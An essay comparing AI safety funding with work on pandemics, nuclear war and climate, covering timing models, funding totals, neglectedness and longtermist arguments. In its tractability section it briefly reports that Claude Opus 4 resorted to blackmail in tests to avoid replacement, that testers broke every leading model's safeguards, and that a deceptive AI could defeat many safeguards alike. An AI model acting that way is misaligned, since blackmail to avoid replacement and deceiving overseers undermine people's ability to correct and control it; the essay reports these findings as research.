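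Work on the other risks can also protect people from AI. An AI that tried to harm humanity would probably have to use something physical, such as a pathogen, a power grid or missiles. Vaccines, secure control systems and smaller arsenals would make these harder for either a terrorist or an AI to exploit. They would help less against an AI capable enough to find a method nobody had prepared for.

AI also helps defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Companies still have to install such fixes, often on old machines that they cannot easily switch off, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Funding that work might reduce AI-assisted attacks more than another study of how well AI can hack.

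Some of the disagreement comes from labels. The Lancet Commission counts an AI-designed pathogen as an AI risk, but it could also count as a pandemic risk. A broader category always contains at least as much risk, but that doesn't make it a better one to fund. Every danger from AI involves computers, so "computer risk" is at least as large as AI risk, yet this is no reason to fund computer safety in general. A donor learns more by comparing particular projects, such as a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and a factory that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

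### Why the order might matter

The second argument for putting AI first dates from 2003, when Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compared the risks of developing superintelligence before and after advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build weapons molecule by molecule. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could protect people from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

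Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 percent chance. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30 percent, assuming that safe superintelligence would eliminate the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 44 percent, because the 80 percent chance of surviving it is followed by a 30 percent risk from superintelligence. But if hurrying leaves too little time for safety work and raises the risk from superintelligence above 44 percent, developing it first is more dangerous.

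Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals, accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risks but can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could change the order in which technologies arrive without rushing AI.

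### McAleese's model of delay

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which Stephen McAleese wrote as the final project for a course, puts rough numbers on this trade-off. Delaying superintelligence by a year gives researchers another year to make it safe, but leaves humanity exposed to every other danger for a year longer. Delay lowers the total risk only if it removes more AI risk than the other risks add in the meantime. Written out in full, the condition is:

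a₀ − a₁ > h × (1 − a₁)

Here a₀ is the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives now, a₁ is that chance if it arrives a year later, and h is the chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe during that year. The last term is needed because dying in a pandemic the year before superintelligence arrives makes a difference only if superintelligence would have gone well. McAleese uses a simpler version without this term.

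McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by one percentage point. The figures for other risks come from Ord's *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and similar state risks add only about 0.003 percent a year, so if they were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies add much more, about 8 percent over the century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, which is a simplification, h, the yearly risk from non-AI dangers, rises to about 0.09 percent.

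The table shows calculations for that case and for an invented one in which AI risk starts at 2 percent and falls at the same relative pace. Both calculations assume that superintelligence, if it goes well, ends all other risks.

| | AI risk if it arrives now | AI risk removed per year of delay | Other risk added per year of delay | Total risk if AI arrives now | Total risk if AI arrives in ten years |
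|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High AI risk | 50% | 1 point | 0.09 points | 50% | 40.5% |
| Low AI risk | 2% | 0.04 points | 0.09 points | 2% | 2.5% |

In the first case, a ten-year delay lowers the total risk by almost a fifth. In the second, it raises the total by about a quarter, because the other dangers accumulate faster than safety research makes AI safer. The delay leaves the total unchanged when AI risk is about 4 percent. Ord's estimate of 10 percent for unaligned AI would therefore favour delay, and the tournament experts' 3 percent would favour speed, although both figures include the chance that such AI never arrives this century.

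McAleese's estimate of one point a year is the weakest input, since nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk. Delay could even raise AI risk. As chips become cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, and some of them might spend little on safety. A war between great powers would also make it harder to agree on limits, so work on peace and nuclear weapons has the further benefit of protecting the cooperation that AI safety may need.

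### How much the order adds to the case for AI safety

The benefit of AI safety work against other risks is easy to overstate. At 0.09 percent a year, the other risks add up to about 8.6 percent over a century. If safe superintelligence removed all of them, a world that avoided an AI catastrophe would be certain to survive the century, instead of having a 91 percent chance. That would make preventing the catastrophe about 9 percent more valuable. Over a thousand years, the same calculation makes it about two and a half times as valuable.

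The effect on rival causes is larger. If safe superintelligence arrives in ten years, people working on the other dangers can prevent at most ten years of risk, or 0.9 points instead of 8.6 over the century. This holds only if superintelligence protects everyone. If it removed only half of the yearly risk, nearly 5 points would remain over the century.

McAleese assumes, more or less by definition, that an aligned superintelligence would give complete protection, because it would pose no danger itself and could eliminate the other risks. But an AI that faithfully obeys one government might make war more likely. In 2003 Bostrom thought superintelligence would probably develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. A rival that saw such weapons coming would have a reason to attack before they were ready. To get the protection McAleese assumes, people would therefore have to settle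 who controls the AI, as well as make sure it does what its controllers want.

### The same argument as a case for speed

Bostrom's later work is closer to the case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that the medicine it made possible would raise this to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97.

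Bostrom finds that if people can wait for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually short. It exceeds ten years mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

McAleese's inputs lead to a different answer from Bostrom's mainly because the two count different harms from waiting. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If they have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, almost 30 times the 0.09 percent annual figure for other existential risks. If h is 2.5 percent, delay is not worthwhile even in the table's high-risk case, and AI risk would have to exceed about 56 percent to justify it. In the preface to his paper, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential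 risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a few percent risk from deploying AGI, given the other dangers it faces. It adds that selfish developers who wanted to survive would accept more. Better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner, which could cancel part of the benefit.

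In one respect, the case for developing AI quickly is stronger because AI can increase other risks. If models that fall short of superintelligence made the other dangers ten times as likely, the yearly risk from those dangers, h, would be 0.9 percent, and delay would lower the total risk only if AI risk were above about 31 percent. A long pause at that stage would leave people exposed to attackers helped by AI before the AI that was supposed to protect them existed.

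Reducing the other risks has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting less dangerous. With McAleese's original inputs, delay is worthwhile if AI risk is above about 4.3 percent. Halving the danger from engineered pandemics would lower that threshold to about 3.5 percent. A government that wanted more time for AI safety research would then have another reason to fund vaccines.

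## Is AI safety short of money and people, and would more of them help?

For years, one of the best reasons to give to AI safety was that hardly anyone else did, but that reason is weakening fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 charitable funders. Its figures total about $566 million for 2025, and its estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

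Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of both totals. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

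Governments also pay for some of the work. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The table compares charitable giving to AI safety with spending on the other risks. The climate and pandemic figures come from 80,000 Hours. The nuclear figures are rougher, and some are older.

| Risk | Amount per year | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $566 million | Charitable grants | 2025 |
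| AI | $1.85 billion | Charitable grants expected, some covering several years | 2026 |
| Pandemics | $1 billion | Philanthropy | 2024 |
| Pandemics | $1–10 billion | All spending, weighted by relevance to the worst pandemics | About 2024 |
| Pandemics | $130 billion | All work to prevent and limit outbreaks, mostly by governments | 2024 |
| Climate change | $6–10 billion | Philanthropy | 2024 |
| Climate change | $1.6 trillion | All climate finance, including commercial investment | Mid-2020s |
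| Nuclear war | About $50 million | Philanthropy | Early 2020s |
| Nuclear war | About $2.5 billion | US government non-proliferation programmes | Mid-2020s |

If charitable funding for pandemic work has stayed near its 2024 level, AI safety has gone from receiving about half as much charitable money as pandemic work to nearly twice as much in a year. Governments still spend far more on pandemics and climate change than on AI safety. Nuclear war is now by far the most neglected of the four risks among private donors.

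### Why the totals disagree

Estimates differ even for a single funder. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million instead of $351 million, because it adds up two public lists of grants, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Those lists also leave out some of the largest AI grants of 2026.

Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If grantees took two years to spend the whole $1 billion, the 2026 total would be nearer $1.35 billion.

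The same money can also appear in several totals. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had more than £27 million for research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and the other backers include charitable funders. An analyst could reasonably record OpenAI's share as either government or company spending, but could also mistakenly count it as both.

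The biggest omission is the AI companies' own safety staff. In 2026 a journalist counted about 373 of them working full-time at four leading companies, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, they would add about $370 million a year.

Whether a company's work should count as AI safety depends on what the work does, not on who pays for it. A company would try to stop its chatbot from leaking customers' data even if nobody worried about extinction. But some of the most relevant research can happen only inside a company, because outsiders rarely get full access to unreleased models. It is hard for outsiders to tell these two kinds of work apart. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to sort companies' publications by title, which reveals little about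 how much staff time each project took.

Counts of people vary for similar reasons. Stephen McAleese counted only people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and found about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended and limiting the damage if they don't. It estimates that "a few thousand" work on all the most important AI risks, but only tens on one of them, the use of AI to concentrate power.

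### How 80,000 Hours came to put AI first

80,000 Hours has always ranked problems partly by how neglected they are. In 2009 its founders favoured global health because they had concluded that the best work there could do about 100 times as much good as typical work on social problems in rich countries. They then looked for even larger and more neglected problems. Their first published list, in 2014, put global catastrophic risks third and singled out biological risks. AI has been at the top since 2016, with pandemics close behind.

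80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* revised the ranking in June 2025. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and moved nuclear weapons into a broader entry on great-power conflict. 80,000 Hours now considers loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics nearly tied.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* repeated the argument in February 2026. AI could replace human labour in the fields that drive innovation, including AI research, and so transform society within decades or less. That would bring several severe dangers at once, and only a few thousand people are preparing for them. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

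Those comparisons exaggerate the gap because they count only the people focused on the worst AI risks, but everyone at two large organisations, most of whom do not work on preventing a global catastrophe. The number of people focused on the worst pandemics may also be small.

80,000 Hours accepts that bottlenecks could prevent such a rapid transformation. It would still prepare for one if the chance were only 10 percent, but concedes that the uncertainty makes AI harder to compare with a problem like factory farming. In June 2025 it called its focus on AI "a significant bet". It also discloses that its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, so its ranking, the best known in favour of AI safety, is not independent of that donor's judgement.

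80,000 Hours suggests that work on AI risk could plausibly do 100 times as much good as work on global health, partly because AI risk receives less than 1 percent as much investment. If AI safety spending has doubled since that estimate and nothing else has changed, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 50, which is below the roughly 100 that 80,000 Hours wants before it is reasonably confident in a ranking.

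### Is AI safety still neglected?

Much more money may be coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned stock market listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion, most of it probably to causes other than AI safety. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, describes a model that narrows the figure by accounting for how much donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. If AI safety received a tenth of the $40 billion, its charitable funding would roughly triple again.

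So far, the growth has come mainly from people who were already convinced. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all long been in the field, and that public attention had brought in few new ones.

Attention in Washington has not produced a law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month. But Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. Political interest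 does not by itself add to safety spending, but it can make each extra person more useful, because a well-drafted law is worth more when legislators are looking for one.

The formula for comparing risks shows how the extra money changes the value of the next dollar. This table uses real spending figures for S but keeps the invented probabilities and success rates from the earlier example, so it does not estimate either risk.

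| Spending counted | S | Risk removed by the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI, charitable grants in 2025 | $566 million | 15 in a million |
| AI, charitable grants expected in 2026 | $1.85 billion | 5 in a million |
| Pandemics, philanthropy | $1 billion | 7 in a million |
| Pandemics, upper estimate for the worst cases | $10 billion | 0.7 in a million |

The next $10 million for AI safety does about a third as much good as it did a year earlier, and the size of that drop doesn't depend on the invented inputs. AI safety falls from first place to second if only philanthropic spending on pandemics is counted. It stays well ahead if pandemic spending is counted more broadly, at $10 billion, although doubling that broader spending should also remove more of the risk.

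Other causes have gained money as well. GiveWell expects its grants, mostly for global health, to rise from $418 million in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, GiveWell has lowered the standard a grant must meet from eight times its benchmark to six. Its weakest grants may therefore do about a quarter less good per dollar than before, while its total more than doubles. GiveWell can expand this much with so little loss because it is a small part of a very large field. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of all charitable money for AI safety, so expanding its funding there probably uses up good opportunities faster.

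AI safety is still badly neglected compared with work on AI capabilities. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more capable, and the $1.85 billion for safety is less than 1 percent of even $200 billion. If more capable models are more dangerous, safety work has to grow quickly just to keep the risk from rising.

### Whether people are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and it sees more promising projects than people to do them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which is partly a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, describes critical gaps that have attracted no good applications. The organisation's grantmakers increasingly seek out founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted.

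The organisation is hiring, so it has a reason to emphasise a shortage of people, but its behaviour fits the claim. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to establish an institute. A funder short of money would probably have taken longer.

Smaller projects still struggle to get funding. Manifund describes a 2026 round in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications. The round had only $1 million and funded 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost about $1.8 million, a thousandth of the funding expected for the field this year. The money was available elsewhere in the field, but nobody had moved it to those projects.

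Extra money may also move existing experts between organisations without adding new experts. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute has listed as its chief scientist. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. When a grant draws a researcher away from one of them, spending rises by the full grant but the amount of research may hardly change. Higher salaries have a similar effect. AI safety is therefore probably more neglected when measured by work done than by money spent, and the next dollar buys less work than it used to.

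Someone who can start a good organisation, or judge which ones to fund, may add more than a typical donor. A donor can still help by paying to train new people, although the trainees will take time to become useful.

### What would count as progress?

More people and money help only if the resulting work reduces the risk. In the invented AI example, doubling all spending lowers the chance of catastrophe from 3 percent to 2.94 percent. Nobody could observe a change that small, so researchers have to look for measurable signs of progress instead.

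Global health has much better measures of progress. Oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, cut the death rate among patients from 30 percent to 3 percent, and annual deaths fell from 4.6 million to 1.6 million over about four decades. Vaccination eradicated smallpox. Clean energy has a good indirect measure in the cost of solar power, which fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2019. Cheap solar power attracts buyers who have no interest in the climate.

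Nuclear disarmament is closer to AI safety, because its success is also hard to prove. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The cuts limit how much damage a war could do, but 12,000 warheads could still cause a catastrophe, and nobody can count the wars that the cuts prevented. Work to prevent other rare disasters has the same problem, though 80,000 Hours thinks it is much harder to know whether AI work is succeeding than whether pandemic work is.

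The evidence on AI safeguards is mixed at best. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 study in which human testers got past the safeguards of every leading model they tried, and automated attacks usually had a success rate of about 90 percent. Safeguards may still stop attackers with little skill or patience, but nobody knows how many. Researchers have been better at finding faults than at removing them. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, despite extensive training to be honest and harmless. Finding this in a test is useful because it shows developers that the training was inadequate before the model has the same opportunity in real life.

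Earlier funding also left the field better prepared for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Redwood later took part in the investigation, which came too late to prevent that attack but makes the next one easier to recognise.

Regulation has even less of a track record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results for powerful systems with the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials may have learned something from the reports, but there is no good evidence that the reports lowered the risk. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may last longer, but they are too new to judge.

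80,000 Hours argues that the problem is tractable because people decide how to build and use AI. This shows that the risk can change, but it doesn't show how much another $10 million would change it. A better argument is that many small improvements could add up. If 20 safeguards each removed 5 percent of the remaining risk, together they would remove 64 percent. But that calculation requires the safeguards to fail for different reasons, and an AI able to deceive its overseers might defeat most of them in the same way.

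Research could be worth funding even if it fails to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours points out that if researchers learned early that the problem is too hard, the case for pausing development would be stronger. How useful that discovery would be depends on whether governments and companies would act on it.

### Can safety research speed up AI?

Companies most readily adopt safety methods that improve their products, much as solar power spread because it became cheap. One objection to AI safety research is therefore that it can make AI more useful and so bring the danger sooner.

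The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method because many human goals are too hard to write down as rules. It also helped turn systems that only continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes how RLHF went from a separate safety topic to part of mainstream machine learning.

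Defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and would soon have developed something like RLHF without safety researchers. That is plausible, but it would mean that those researchers deserve little credit for making models easier to direct, as well as little blame for the race.

A more useful reply is to compare the risk a safety project removes with the risk it adds by speeding up AI. McAleese guesses that each year of research removes one percentage point of risk. At that rate, bringing superintelligence forward by a month adds about 0.08 points, so a project that removed half a point would still be worthwhile unless it sped AI up by more than six months. Nobody has measured either effect for a real project. RLHF may have sped up the whole industry by that much, but few other projects plausibly could.

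The objection also applies much more to some projects than to others. A better training method can go straight into a product, whereas an investigation of a break-in or a test for dangerous abilities does little to make a model more useful. Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritizes efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. A donor who worries about speeding AI up can support such work and leave research that improves products to the companies that will profit from it.

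## Does the case depend on valuing the far future?

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to prevent an AI disaster that might kill them. Many people first hear about extinction from AI as part of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Those who find that view implausible often stop worrying about AI too. Leaving out future people does change how much the disaster matters and how it ranks beside others.

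### The longtermist argument

Longtermists multiply a small change in the chance of extinction by the number of people who would live if humanity survived. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider a future in which humanity stays on Earth for another million years, about as long as a mammal species typically lasts, with ten billion people in each century. That comes to 100 trillion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then do as much good as saving a million people.

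Their main estimate is ten billion times larger, at 10²⁴ lives, because people might settle other planets or build conscious computer programs whose lives also count. The largest possibilities dominate any average of this kind. A 0.01 percent chance that humans fill the Milky Way would alone add 10³² lives.

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1 percent of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. They consider both guesses conservative but acknowledge that no hard evidence supports the second. On these figures, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives if the future holds 100 trillion people, or a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future population. The same $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives,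 or one life for every $4,000.

The size of the future is no reason to put AI ahead of other causes of extinction, because extinction from any cause would lose the same future. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on reducing risk from AI is about 5,000 times as effective as $100 spent on pandemics. That gap comes entirely from their assumptions about risk and cost, and for pandemics they used a very expensive programme to strengthen health systems in general. Longtermism matters more to the comparison when one of the dangers would leave survivors, as a nuclear war probably would.

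### What a government would pay to protect people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a democracy can't use the longtermist argument because it would justify too much sacrifice. If future lives count for so much, almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and would soon lose the support of most voters.

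Shulman and Thornley instead use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk figures for the next century from Ord, who estimates 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

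They propose a package of measures for the US government to fund over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They add up the costs to about $320 billion, allow for as much as $400 billion, and expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

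1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. US agencies estimate what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, for example from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life saved, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
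3. Agencies give less weight to benefits that arrive later. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80 percent of it goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

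The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the risk is 1.85 percent per decade, the package has to remove only about a twentieth of it. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave lower forecasts for 2100, which work out at about 0.13 percent per decade for extinction and 1.2 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The chance of losing 5 billion people must lie between the two, so the package would have to remove between a twelfth of the risk, which is plausible, and three-quarters of it, which is not.

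The result is also less informative about AI than about pandemics, which account for roughly $300 billion of the cost. AI safety receives at most $10 billion, so the package could pass even if the AI work achieved nothing. Still, if lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the AI work would justify its own $10 billion cost by lowering the risk by only about 15 in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies a reduction of about 100 in a million for that sum, though over a century instead of a decade.

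Pandemic work, unlike AI safety, has a further argument that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package cost.

### Two sums about AI alone

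Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, makes a similar calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In his main case, he assumes that the risk is 1 percent over the next decade, that no amount of spending could remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations.

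Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. This happened when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the other inputs stay as they were in the main case, the best level of spending falls to zero at a risk of roughly 0.3 percent per decade. When the tournament forecasts are spread evenly to 2100, the AI experts' estimate is just above that level, at about 0.4 percent per decade, and the superforecasters' estimate is far below it, at about 0.05 percent.

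A recommendation to spend nothing depends on a pessimistic view of what the first dollars achieve. In Jones's main case, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in a million, because the model includes almost no cheap opportunities to reduce it. If returns are closer to logarithmic, early spending does much more good, and some of it would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' level of risk. Such returns would also count against the 15.8 percent figure, because later spending would achieve much less than the first few billion dollars.

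The simplest calculation comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained why he had joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's new institute, which wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is 0.1 percent of everyone alive, so the calculation requires no assumptions about future generations or the price of a life.

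Gowers means 0.1 percentage points. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1 percent of a 3 percent risk, they would save about 240,000 lives. The calculation doesn't specify the total risk, but the work can't remove more risk than exists. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, mathematicians would have to remove more than a quarter of it to achieve a 0.1-point reduction. Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to do far more than better theory, especially in the short term.

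Even so, the calculation could be off by a very large factor without changing the conclusion. Tsimerman's institute has a $10 million grant, which would save about 2,500 lives if spent on bednets. To match that, the institute would have to lower the chance of extinction by only 3 in ten million, about 3,000 times less than Gowers supposes. Nobody knows whether it can do even that. Gowers, who had worried mainly about climate change, joined because he was unsure how worried to be about AI and thought stakes this high deserved more people's attention.

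### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Longtermists often argue both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim undermines the second.

Suppose that humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century and that every century of survival is equally valuable. The chance of surviving this century is 80 percent, the chance of also surviving the next is 64 percent, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected length of the future:

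0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 centuries

Now suppose we remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. The first term rises to 1, the second to 0.8, and the total becomes 5. Complete safety this century adds only one century, because the later dangers remain. Lowering this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent adds a tenth of a century. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every century adds only slightly more than half a century.

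The benefit is larger if the danger is temporary. If the 20 percent risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries before the risk falls to 0.1 percent, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive that long anyway.

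Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than the spending removes them. Settlements on Mars would help if an asteroid hit Earth, but would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

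Thorstad sets aside another possible reason, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. Those who argue that safe superintelligence would protect people from everything else are hoping for this. If superintelligence ended the period within a century and left a risk of 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20 centuries. A longtermist who puts AI first can therefore answer Thorstad, but only by assuming that superintelligence will give lasting protection.

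The table applies Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI to different views of whose lives count. The first two results are theirs.

| Lives that count | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future lives | 1 trillion |
| 100 trillion future lives | 100 |
| All lives, with a constant 20% risk per century | 0.05 |
| Only people alive today | 0.008 |

If risk stays constant over time, as Thorstad assumes, AI safety loses nearly all of its longtermist advantage, but it still saves about twice as many lives per dollar as bednets, which save a life for $4,000. If only people alive today count, AI safety costs about $12,500 per life, and bednets save three times as many lives per dollar. A government that pays $7 million to save a life on the roads should still consider $12,500 a bargain, but a donor who can give anywhere should not, because the same money would save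 more lives if spent on bednets.

That comparison uses Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low risk estimate of 0.1 percent. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.03 lives, roughly the same as bednets. If it is 3 percent, as the AI experts estimate, $100 saves 0.24 lives, about ten times as many as bednets. A donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably choose either. All these results rely on the guess that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk.

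### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Another objection is that longtermists base their choices on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill think this objection is among the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

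Rejecting these gambles also causes problems. Imagine a series of bets that starts with a guaranteed benefit, where each later bet has a slightly lower chance of winning but a much larger prize. Someone who keeps trading each bet for the next ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid that, they must at some point refuse a much larger prize because of a slightly lower chance of winning. Refusing at any particular point looks arbitrary, but many people would prefer that to letting a thousand people die.

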